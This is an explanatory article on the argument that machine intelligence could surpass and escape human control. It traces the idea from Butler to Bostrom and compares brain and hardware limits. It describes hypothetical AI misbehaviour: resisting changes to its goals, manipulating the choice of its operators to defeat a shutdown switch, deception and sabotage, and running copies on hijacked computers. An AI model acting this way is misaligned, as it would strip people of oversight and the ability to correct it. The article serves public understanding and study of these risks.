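# Machine intelligence beyond biological limits, and whether it would outrun human control and interests

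## The argument in outline and where it came from

Machine intelligence may one day far exceed human intelligence, and writers have long argued that people would then lose control of it. Their argument has two parts. The first is that human intelligence is limited by the size and speed of the brain, and machines do not share those limits. The second is that a machine more capable than any person would be dangerous even without malice if it gave human welfare no weight in its decisions. Computer scientists, philosophers and economists dispute both parts, and since about 2023 the dispute has spread from a small circle of specialists to the wider public.

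### Terms

In this debate, "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whatever the ends are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard defence of this usage in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He chose it because it bears most directly on what a system would do, and set aside richer notions of reason that include wanting the right things. He borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, which would make him highly intelligent in this sense.

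An agent is a system that has goals about the world and chooses actions it expects to achieve them. A thermostat hardly qualifies, while a program that books travel and tries another airline when the first flight is full comes much closer. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake. It pursues an instrumental goal, such as money for most people, because it helps achieve a final goal. Agents often change their instrumental goals as they learn more, while their final goals can stay fixed.

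A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in nearly every cognitive field. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these fields, and left open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. Companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but they do not count as superintelligences because they are not single intellects and do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a live conversation.

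### Six premises

With these terms the argument runs in six steps. Each has its own opponents.

1. Biology bounds human intelligence. Few people deny this. Those who regard AI as an ordinary technology answer that people have always worked around the brain's limits with writing, instruments and institutions, so the fair comparison is between machines and people who have machines.
2. Machines escape those bounds and can go well beyond human intelligence, since they can be faster, larger and easier to copy. Some critics expect machine intelligence to meet limits of its own, because experiments take time and much of the world resists prediction. Others doubt that computation could ever amount to thought.
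3. Intelligence gives power, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Sceptics reply that power comes from money, law, armies and the cooperation of other people, and that the cleverest people seldom rule.
4. A very capable machine may have final goals that leave out human welfare. Some moral realists disagree, holding that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see what is good and be moved by it. Many engineers disagree for a more practical reason: they expect training on human writing and human feedback to instil human values well enough.
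5. A machine that pursued such goals would harm people. Against this, some argue that its ambitions might be modest, or that it would gain more from trade than from conflict. Others accept that machines might displace humanity and deny that this would be a disaster, provided the successors were worthy ones.
6. People could not correct the machine in time. Those who expect slow and visible progress reject this step, because engineers would find faults in weaker systems and repair them before stronger ones arrived.

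If all six claims hold, building such machines carries a risk of disempowerment, in which humanity lastingly loses its ability to decide its own future. The conclusion is limited to a risk because the claim about the machines' goals is only that they may leave people out.

Setting the argument out this way makes it easier to see where people disagree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has warned of its dangers since the early 2000s, once gave the economist Bryan Caplan a similar numbered list and asked which statement he denied. Caplan (2016) went through it point by point, complained about the jargon, and immediately agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

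Breaking the argument into steps also shows how moderate differences of judgment can leave informed people far apart. If someone gives each of six steps a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier steps hold, the probability of all six is about 26 per cent. At 95 per cent a step it is about 74 per cent, and at 50 per cent a step it is under 2 per cent. This calculation covers only one route to disaster. Someone who also worries about dictators armed with obedient machines would have to add that risk separately.

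Earlier statements divided the argument differently. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, examined three claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would then probably follow through an intelligence explosion, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value while a controlled one would benefit them enormously. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine intelligence driven by machines that design better machines. The six steps above do not require one, because a slow rise past human ability would also satisfy the claims about intelligence and power, though it would give people more time to make corrections.

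### From Butler to Bostrom

Luke Muehlhauser compiled a timeline of the argument from 1863 to 1993 and concluded in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) that its parts developed gradually over many decades as successive writers took them up and changed them.

The timeline opens in 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler sent a New Zealand newspaper a letter headed "Darwin Among the Machines". Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints the full text. Butler applied the new theory of evolution to machinery, suggesting that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. He argued that people were steadily giving machines a self-regulating power that would serve them as intellect has served us, and that over the ages humans would become the inferior race.

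Butler's own successors are serene and rather kind, though the newsletter's introduction describes them as hostile. People would be to them what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off than in their present wild state. Butler reasoned that the machines would be kind because they depend on people to build, feed and repair them. But he saw that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce, and that people had every interest in helping them do so. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once, though it is hard to tell how serious he was. Butler's lasting contribution was the idea that people could lose their supremacy by pursuing their own convenience, with no enemy involved. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he turned the idea into the history of a country that had destroyed its advanced machines for fear of what they would become.

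Computers existed by 1951, when Alan Turing took up *Erewhon* in a talk called "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He predicted that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage people should expect them to take control. In a second talk that year, Turing mentioned switching off the power at strategic moments as a remedy, but said that even if this worked, humans would feel greatly humbled as a species. He placed the danger within the next millennium.

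Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the vision of machines taking control as comic-strip stuff. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot read it as gentle mockery of people who fear machines, with a serious edge. On another reading, the talks satirize intellectuals who expected their own kind of work to stay beyond any machine. The prediction is still serious on that reading, because the satire works only if machines really could do the work. But Turing did not explain why the machines would take control or what they would do with it, and his talks offer little support for anything beyond the claim that machines could surpass people.

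Other parts of the argument appeared at about the same time. Muehlhauser's timeline includes lectures from 1948 and 1949 in which the mathematician John von Neumann proposed a threshold of complexity for automata. Automata below the threshold would be able to build only things simpler than themselves, while any automaton above it could build something more complex than itself. The timeline also includes Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which machines carry out their orders to serve people and guard them from harm by interfering in every part of human life and lobotomising those who resist.

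Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, treated the kind of scenario in Williamson's story as an engineering problem. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. He cited checkers programs that learned from the record of their own games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He did not claim that machines were generally superior, because the programs were weak in the endgame and he thought the brain would stay ahead at some level of reasoning for a long time. He argued that a machine can escape its designer's effective control even while it is less intelligent overall.

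Wiener then imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning differ from what the country really wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the nation. Similarly, a computer that runs a bottle factory for maximum output may bankrupt the owner by making bottles nobody will buy. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener concluded that since machines may act too fast for anyone to intervene, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". A mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want it to pursue is now called misalignment, and Wiener's essay is an early and clear statement of the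 problem. Wiener also made a less familiar argument about slavery. Masters want slaves to be both intelligent and wholly subservient, but he thought complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, proposed a way that machines might become far more intelligent than people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it were "docile enough" to explain how people could keep control of it.

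Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. To estimate its worth, he took another author's figure for the economist J. M. Keynes, at least 100,000 million pounds, and suggested a million times as much. He was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative, because the human race might also become redundant. Muehlhauser's timeline quotes a 1959 paper in which Good held that the outcome could be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 Good explained why a power switch would be a poor safeguard. The machine could recommend its own operators, choose people with no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He thought people had to watch the machine's "motivation", just as they should with politicians.

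In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the name Singularity to the moment when technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, beyond which existing models of the future fail. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He quoted Good's passage, including its condition, but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and he listed the physical extinction of humanity among the possible results.

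Vinge also argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able than an unrestricted one. Competitors would therefore build the unrestricted kind, and a law against it would only ensure that somebody else built it first. This argument depends on human incentives rather than on how a superintelligence would behave. He described how his prediction could fail, too. If the brain's computing power turned out to be far greater than most experts believed, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s and the runaway would never begin.

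Earlier writers had mostly assumed that a superior machine would have purposes that made it a rival to people, or had borrowed those purposes from fiction. Bostrom and Yudkowsky made the purposes themselves the subject. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. The deliberately silly example illustrates that great ability need not come with an aim that a person would recognise as sensible. Similarly, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence might answer moral questions better than any human, but its actions would still depend on the goals its designers had given it.

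Despite the paper's paperclip example, Bostrom favoured building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He thought that it would probably come sooner or later, and that a friendly superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as war with advanced nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argued that an AI could harm people out of indifference. The AI neither hates you nor loves you, he wrote in a line that people still repeat, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Bostrom (2012) named the two underlying claims. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom� applied it only to which agents are possible, and left open which ones engineers are likely to build. Instrumental convergence is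 the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as survival and resources.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom brought the whole argument together at book length, though all six steps had been in print for years and several for decades. He compared our position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas, and argued that ours could come to depend on machines in the same way. The comparison recalls Butler's horses and dogs. In a review, Brundage (2015) judged the book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature.

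### Who holds what

The best-known scientist to have taken up the argument is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He left industry in 2023 and has campaigned on AI safety since. In a mid-2025 lecture, described in the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*, he argued that large language models understand language and that AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. Besides loss of control, he warned Goldberg (2026) of crime, election interference and autonomous weapons in the hands of bad actors, and of massive job losses. According to the Global Risk Institute's *The Hinton Lectures*, the researcher Owain Evans used the November 2025 lecture series named after Hinton to present ways in which advanced systems can act against human interests, including deception and sabotage.

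Others on this side emphasize different steps. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, and the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, mainly doubt that people could correct a superintelligence. Both supported the institute's October 2025 statement, which called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, is known for work on how goals go wrong in training. In a 2019 paper, he and his co-authors argued that training can produce a system with an objective its makers never chose. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings, has stressed the risk that people will gradually hand over more decisions to systems they no longer understand.

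Some of them have estimated the risk. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, and the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 per cent. These are personal estimates, not based on any record of past cases. They also cover different outcomes, since many people might survive a takeover, and humanity's future could be damaged without one.

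On the other side, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, complained in early 2026 that talk of doom frightens people away from the investment that would make AI safer. His objection is to the effects of the warnings and doesn't address whether they are true. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wants policy to rest on "science, not science fiction", and focuses on how present systems affect people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor address the argument itself in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They deny that intelligence translates directly into power, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades as electricity did, and think people can stay in control throughout by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They give no probability of catastrophe of their own because they think such figures are too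 unreliable to guide policy.

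## The limits of the brain and the ways machines avoid them

The first two steps of the argument rest on a comparison between the brain and computer hardware. Few people dispute the figures, but it is harder to decide what they imply about intelligence, because the brain makes up for its slow parts by running a great many of them at once.

### Energy, heat and wiring

A neuron fires by sending a brief electrical pulse along a fibre called an axon. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and the pulses travel at 120 metres a second or less, according to a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reproduced in full in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The whole brain could never sustain that peak firing rate. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) cites an estimate that neurons in the neocortex, the folded outer layer that handles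 much of perception and thought, can sustain an average of only about seven firings a second.

Energy may help explain why our ancestors' brains grew no larger, but it hardly limits brain size today. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared the glucose that brains consume in six species, from mice to humans. The number of neurons varied more than a thousandfold, but consumption per neuron varied by only 40 per cent and showed no trend with brain size. A brain's energy use is therefore close to proportional to its number of neurons, at about 6 kilocalories a day per billion. The 86 billion neurons of a human brain use 516 kilocalories a day, which is why an organ with 2 per cent of the body's mass takes about 20 per cent of its energy. Twice as many neurons would need another 516 kilocalories a day. A forager would feel that extra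 demand in a bad season, but someone who lives near a supermarket would not.

Hofman doubts that energy, heat or birth limits the brain. Blood carries the heat away, and a larger brain could evolve a stronger circulation. He cites modelling by Cochrane and colleagues in which heat and metabolism become the main constraint only at ten or more times the present size. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, but primates with larger brains have evolved longer periods of growth after birth, and the brains of our upright-walking ancestors roughly tripled in size in 2.5 million years.

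Wiring is a harder problem, and Hofman bases his argument on it. The brain's grey matter holds neurons and their short local connections, while the white matter consists of the long axons that link distant regions. If each of U units had a direct line to every other, the brain would need U(U − 1) lines, or 90 for ten units and 9,900 for a hundred. Brains save space by grouping neurons into modules and linking each module to only some of the others. In the human cortex, a module connects to about a thousand others, which is enough for a signal to reach any module in about two steps.

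Even with this economy, white matter grows faster than grey matter as brains get larger. Across monkeys, apes and humans, Hofman found that grey matter volume rises with brain volume to the power 0.985 and white matter volume to the power 1.241, so doubling the size of a brain multiplies its grey matter by about 1.98 and its white matter by about 2.36. White matter makes up 9 per cent of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35 per cent of a human's, and it would make up half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres. Signals also take longer to travel along longer axons. Thicker axons carry them faster but take up more room.

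Hofman then worked out what would happen if primate brains kept growing on the same plan. The cortex and its wiring would fill an ever larger share of the skull and squeeze the structures beneath, such as the cerebellum and the brain stem. In his model, those structures reach their greatest volume when the whole brain measures about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two and a half times the present human size, and have no room left at about 8,750. He takes 3,500 as the point of maximum processing capacity, because a larger brain would have more neurons but would be worse at integrating their activity.

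This is a long extrapolation from living primates, none of which has a brain much larger than 1,400 cubic centimetres on average. It also assumes a link between the volume of the lower brain and processing capacity, and Hofman allows that evolution could produce new structures. Sperm whales have brains five times the size of ours, so his ceiling can apply only to brains built like a primate's. Still, other models that he reviews give similar answers, including one that puts the turning point at 2,800 cubic centimetres. Cochrane and colleagues put the optimum at about twice our present brain volume and judged that the human brain falls 20 to 30 per cent short of it in processing power. On their figures, the best possible brain of our kind would have about 25 to 43 per cent more processing power than ours, which is a modest improvement by the standards of computer engineering.

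### Ten bits per second

People can attend to very little at a time. According to Bostrom, working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for four or five items. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling et al., 2021) adds that people can do only one task at a time if it needs deliberate thought, and that they soon forget much of what they learn.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) tries to put a single number on the speed of human behaviour, measured in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and ten bits settle a choice among 1,024. An advanced typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. Each character carries only about one bit, because English is so predictable that a reader who has seen the start of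 a word can usually guess the rest. The typist therefore works at about 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that this amounts to choosing, each second, among roughly 1,000 strings of letters that the typist might produce.

The fingers may be the bottleneck. Zheng and Meister tested this with people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The solver studies the cube first and turns it only afterwards, so looking and moving can be timed separately. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so taking in one requires 65 bits. A recent record-holder did this in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Memory champions gave similar results. One memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits per second, and another memorised binary digits at about 5. The highest rates in the survey, 30 to 50 bits per second, came from recognising objects in half a second.

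The senses take in far more information than people act on. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister estimate that the cone cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, so people act on roughly one bit in every hundred million. They regard the size of this gap as unexplained. Part of it arises because the eye processes every part of an image at once, while deliberate thought follows one line at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. But as Meister pointed out in Scientific American, a thousand simultaneous thoughts at 10 bits per second each would only narrow the gap, and nobody knows why people cannot think this way.

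The figure of 10 bits per second measures how fast a person makes the choices that determine a task's outcome. It excludes details that don't affect the outcome, such as how hard a typist strikes a key, and most of what the nervous system does to keep the body upright. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals for standing and walking would give a vastly higher rate, though he accepted the argument for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, roughly estimates that describing the positions of 14 groups of joints, each in one of ten positions and sampled ten times a second, would take about 465 bits per second. This overestimates what the brain decides, because the body's next posture depends heavily on its last one.

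People can also do a great deal of thinking to produce little output. A chess player who picks one of 32 moves supplies at most five bits, whether they chose in a second by habit or after an hour of calculation. The limit of 10 bits per second therefore applies to how fast people can read, decide and act, and doesn't measure how good their decisions are.

They do matter for learning, however. At 10 bits per second, nonstop for a hundred years, a person would take in about 3 × 10^10 bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses, the junctions between neurons, could hold at most 50 terabytes, over ten thousand times as much. On this account, people run out of time to learn long before they run out of storage. One objection is that the brain may absorb much more without our noticing. Zheng and Meister respond with an experiment in which kittens grew up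 among vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to a world where lines ran within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the full 180, which amounts to learning only two bits. This answer would be stronger if it covered more than such simple statistics, since a child also learns what particular faces, rooms and streets look like.

Zheng and Meister expect machines to work at kilobits per second and compare people on the roads of the future to snails on a highway. They base this on computing power doubling every two years. That doubling alone doesn't justify the prediction, because extra computing power helps only with tasks for which somebody has a program or a way of training one.

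### Ten advantages of digital minds

Bostrom listed ten ways in which a digital mind could improve on the brain. The first five concern hardware and the rest concern software.

| Advantage | The brain | A digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of elements | Neurons fire at up to about 200 times a second | Processors run at about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Internal communication | Signals travel at 120 metres a second or less | Signals can travel at the speed of light |
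| Number of elements | Somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons | As many as a warehouse, or several, can hold |
| Storage | Four or five items in working memory, perhaps a billion bits in long-term memory | Larger stores with faster access |
| Reliability, lifespan and sensors | Noisy neurons that tire in hours and decline over decades | Reliable parts that do not tire, and as many sensors as its makers attach |
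| Editability | Experiments on living tissue are difficult | Engineers can change a setting and run the program again |
| Duplicability | Every child starts without its parents' knowledge | Exact copies, as many as the hardware can run |
| Goal coordination | Large groups rarely share one purpose | Copies can share a goal |
| Memory sharing | Years of teaching and practice | Copies can exchange files |
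| New modules | Dedicated circuits for sight, language and social life | Equivalent support for engineering, programming or business strategy |

The last row needs explaining. Seeing takes far more computation than geometry but feels easier, because the brain has special machinery for sight and none for geometry. Bostrom suggests that a mind with similar machinery for programming might take in a large program as easily as we take in a room.

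Bostrom illustrated machines' advantage in communication speed by asking how large a mind could be if any two of its parts had to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds. That leaves 5 milliseconds each way, during which a nerve signal travelling at 120 metres a second covers 0.6 metres. A biological brain would therefore have to fit inside a sphere 0.6 metres across, whose volume of 0.113 cubic metres could hold about 80 human brains. For an electronic system, Bostrom gives 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. A sphere of that volume is about 1,050 kilometres across, which implies signals travelling at about 0.7 of the speed of light, close to their speed in optical fibre. At the full speed of light, the sphere could be 1,500 kilometres across, with nearly three times the volume.

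The example is less favourable to machines than it looks. A neuron can fire at most twice in 10 milliseconds, but a processor running at 2 billion cycles a second goes through 20 million cycles while it waits for a reply. Two parts that needed an answer within a single cycle would have to be no more than about five centimetres apart. Machines face the same trade-off between size and speed as brains do, though it limits them far less.

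*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) groups the advantages into four categories. Hardware advantages are greater speed and the capacity to do more things at once. Self-improvement advantages come from a mind's ability to alter its own program. Cooperative advantages include copying, better communication and the transfer of skills. The remaining category, human handicaps, covers flaws that a machine might lack, such as faulty rules of thumb and reasoning biased by social motives. Korteling and colleagues count over 200 such biases in the literature and trace many of them to the way neural tissue works, which would make them hard to correct through training. Machines may not escape all of these biases, because a language model learns from human writing and picks up some human errors of judgment from it.

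Sotala compares copying a program with raising a human worker. A child takes nine months to gestate and close to two or three decades to become productive, and American parents spent between $216,000 and $252,000 on the first 18 years. Copying a program costs only the use of the hardware it runs on. He also describes how an employer could avoid fatigue in digital workers, though not in human ones, by saving a version of the worker while it is rested and motivated and restarting from that version whenever the running one tires.

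### Mortal and digital computation

Hinton reached a similar view about copying by a different route. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), he contrasted two ways of building a machine that learns. One is the digital computer, which separates software from hardware. Its chips are made precisely and run at high enough power that they all carry out the same instructions in the same way, so a program can be moved to another machine. The other way is to use very low-power analogue circuits and let the learning procedure exploit the quirks of each piece of hardware. This saves energy, but what the system learns works only on that hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. Hinton therefore calls such computation mortal. Brains are mortal in his sense, because the strengths of one person's synapses would be useless in another person's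 brain.

A mortal system can pass on its knowledge only by having a younger one imitate its outputs. For people this process is education, which Hinton calls "slow and painful" in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*. Digital copies of a neural network can share knowledge faster. The network's knowledge lies in its weights, numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron affects others. Thousands of identical copies can each train on different data, calculate how their weights should change, and average the changes, so that every copy gains from data that only one was trained on. Hinton says this is why chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

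Hinton supports the point by comparing bandwidths. A sentence carries roughly 100 bits, according to Stellar Moments' summary of one of his lectures. In a podcast quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they average. A teacher would need 10 billion sentences to send as much, which would take about 3,000 years at ten seconds a sentence without a break. Hinton's figures for the advantage vary, from billions of times in the lecture summary to millions in the abstract for his June 2025 talk, in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*.

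The comparison overstates the machines' lead, whichever figure is used. A machine that receives a trillion bits learns less than that, because many of the changes to the weights are tiny or redundant. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) also points out that a short sentence can convey far more than its 100 bits suggest when speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation. Two words from a colleague about which catalyst to try may save a chemist a month. Even with these corrections, copies can combine experience directly, and more efficiently than people can.

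In current AI systems this pooling happens mainly during training. The Korean news article *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), published by OhmyNews, objects that Hinton's language leads the public to imagine thousands of chatbots learning from their users and instantly updating one another. In fact, a deployed language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, and companies make most changes when preparing a new version. When a chatbot seems to remember a customer, the program has usually stored text from earlier conversations and added it to the model's input. The article also doubts that copies could combine their lessons at all, since one might need to raise a weight that another needs to lower. This objection is weaker, because training on many machines already averages conflicting changes. Still, today's products do not match Bostrom's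 picture of a billion copies that synchronise every hour, each knowing what any of them learned.

Other advantages are already in everyday use. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and each starts with everything the original learned. Language models commonly write dozens of words a second. Fifty words a second is 250 bits per second, by the same conversion that gave the typist 10. Many models can take in several hundred thousand words at once, although they do not use every part of a long text equally well. Bostrom also warned against comparing human working memory directly with computer memory. Many models also use separate programs for arithmetic and searches, a crude form of the new modules he had in mind.

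Goal coordination and editing are less advanced. Copies of one model share the same training, but each follows its own user's instructions, so they do not automatically work toward a common goal. Engineers can retrain a copy and compare it with the original, which nobody can do with a person, but they cannot yet reliably edit one chosen belief or habit in a large network without disturbing others.

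### Clock speed and speed of thought

A processor running at 2 billion cycles a second is ten million times as fast as a neuron firing 200 times a second, but this ratio doesn't show how much faster than a person a digital mind would think, because the brain's neurons work in parallel. Between them they have 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and the average neuron fires perhaps once every one to ten seconds, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals pass through synapses every second. One graphics processor of the kind that AI companies bought around 2020 performed up to 10^14 arithmetic operations a second. If a signal at a synapse counts for about as much as one operation, the brain and that processor are roughly equal in speed.

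A fast clock still helps with tasks whose steps depend on one another. Bostrom notes that anything the brain does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred sequential steps, while a processor can carry out long calculations that cannot be done in parallel. Modern computers, however, have gained much of their power by adding processors. Sotala uses Amdahl's law to show how much faster this can make a task. If a fraction f of the task can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n). If 90 per cent can run in parallel, a thousand processors make the task about 9.9 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster.

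More processors may still make a mind better without making it faster. Sotala suggests the effect could resemble a larger working memory, allowing the mind to follow more lines of thought at once and weigh more considerations in each decision. He adds that even a small gain in speed is worth having. A mind that ran 10 per cent faster than an otherwise equal rival would gain more than a month of thinking every year.

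Language models show how far real systems fall short of the ten-millionfold figure. A model usually has to choose one word before it can choose the next, and each choice involves moving a huge number of weights through the chip. At 50 words a second, it writes 25 times as fast as the typist, which is still a large advantage in an office.

A fairer comparison would be based on how much computing power it takes to do what a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and estimated this in several ways. He measured it in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations per second on numbers in a standard computer format. The method he trusted most starts with the 10^13 to 10^15 signals that cross synapses each second and allows between 1 and 100 operations for each. He also allowed up to a million operations a second per neuron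 to determine whether it fires. This gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and saw a less than 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than 10^21.

Another method starts with a part of the brain that computers can imitate and scales up the result. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does the equivalent of a billion calculations a second, which implies 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's output in more detail need far more computation, and scaling up from them gives 10^16 to 10^20. Estimates for copying a particular person's brain are higher still, because a copy must reproduce biological detail that a system with the same abilities wouldn't need. Sotala cites a range of 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s for such emulations, and estimates as low as 10^11 for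 machines that reach intelligence without emulating a brain.

Estimates of the computing power a mind needs vary enough to change conclusions. Sotala calculated how many copies of itself a digital mind could run on hijacked home computers. He took the largest networks of hijacked machines then on record, about 350,000 computers, and assumed that future computers would be a hundred times as powerful and that a mind needs 10^13 FLOP/s. The result was 12,000 copies. With Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the same network would run about 120 copies, and with 10^17 it would run only one.

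Even so, existing machines can reach most of the range. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performed around 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020. A lack of raw computing power is therefore a poor reason to expect machines to fall short of human ability, although the brain uses far less electricity. But Carlsmith warned that creating a mind takes more than the hardware needed to run one. Training requires running a system many times, and someone has to find a training method that works. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go from about 5 million games. Better methods can also improve performance more than better hardware does. Computers solved one production-planning problem that Sotala mentions 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, and better hardware accounted for a factor of only about 1,000.

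The figures give no reason to think that human intelligence is near the highest level possible, and Korteling and colleagues point out that no known physical law prevents people from building systems with much greater computing power and intelligence. Size, lifespan, copying and pooled training give machines advantages that brains cannot acquire. But the contrast in clock speed, the most striking figure in the debate, supports the argument much less than it seems to.

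### Whether people could raise their own limits

One proposal for overcoming the brain's limits is to connect it to computers. Elon Musk has said his company Neuralink aims to build a high-bandwidth link that would let people live in symbiosis with AI. In 2018 he said that communicating through our fingers is "just too slow."

Zheng and Meister think fingers are not the bottleneck, because blindfolded cube solvers took in information no faster than typists put it out. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, which a telephone could handle. The best implants they describe were slower than that. One decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, half the typist's pace. Such devices are valuable to people who cannot move or speak, but they restore an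 ordinary ability without exceeding it. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could get round the limit on conscious thought. Paradromics, which has a commercial interest in the opposite view, concedes that the finding seems to upend hopes of transcendence through brain implants.

Jiang is more cautious about the size of the limit. The measurements so far all come from people using natural bodies, and a faster stream of plans or meanings might exist inside the head, though nobody has shown that it does. Jiang expects real gains from better implants, which can correct errors, guess the next word and save the user some effort, but expects later gains to be smaller. More electrodes record more neural activity, but much of it is words the person considered and rejected, or movements they prepared and then cancelled. The user still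 has to confirm what they mean, which takes as long as any human decision. Implanting skills in the brain looks harder still. A pattern copied from a pianist's cortex would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles and hearing, so Jiang expects stimulation to speed up practice, not replace it.

Genetic enhancement would act on the brain itself. On Hofman's account, a primate brain could in principle double in size before its wiring became self-defeating, and genetic changes might also improve a brain without enlarging it. But progress would be slow, because an enhanced child would need about two decades to grow up and the next improvement would have to wait for another child, while a company can replace its AI models within months.

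Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that enhancing human brains would not let people keep up with machines, because the ultimate limits of machine hardware are far beyond those of any cortex, however enhanced. He expected enhancement to make machines overtake us sooner, since cleverer people would make faster progress in computer science. He still favoured it because he thought it better for a more competent generation to manage the arrival of superintelligence, even with somewhat less time to prepare.

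## Why a machine that is indifferent to people could harm them

If people cannot raise their own limits fast enough to keep up with machines, much depends on the machines' goals. Specialists argue that a capable machine could harm people merely by being indifferent to them, without the hatred or wish to rule that films usually give dangerous machines.

### Any goal at any level of intelligence

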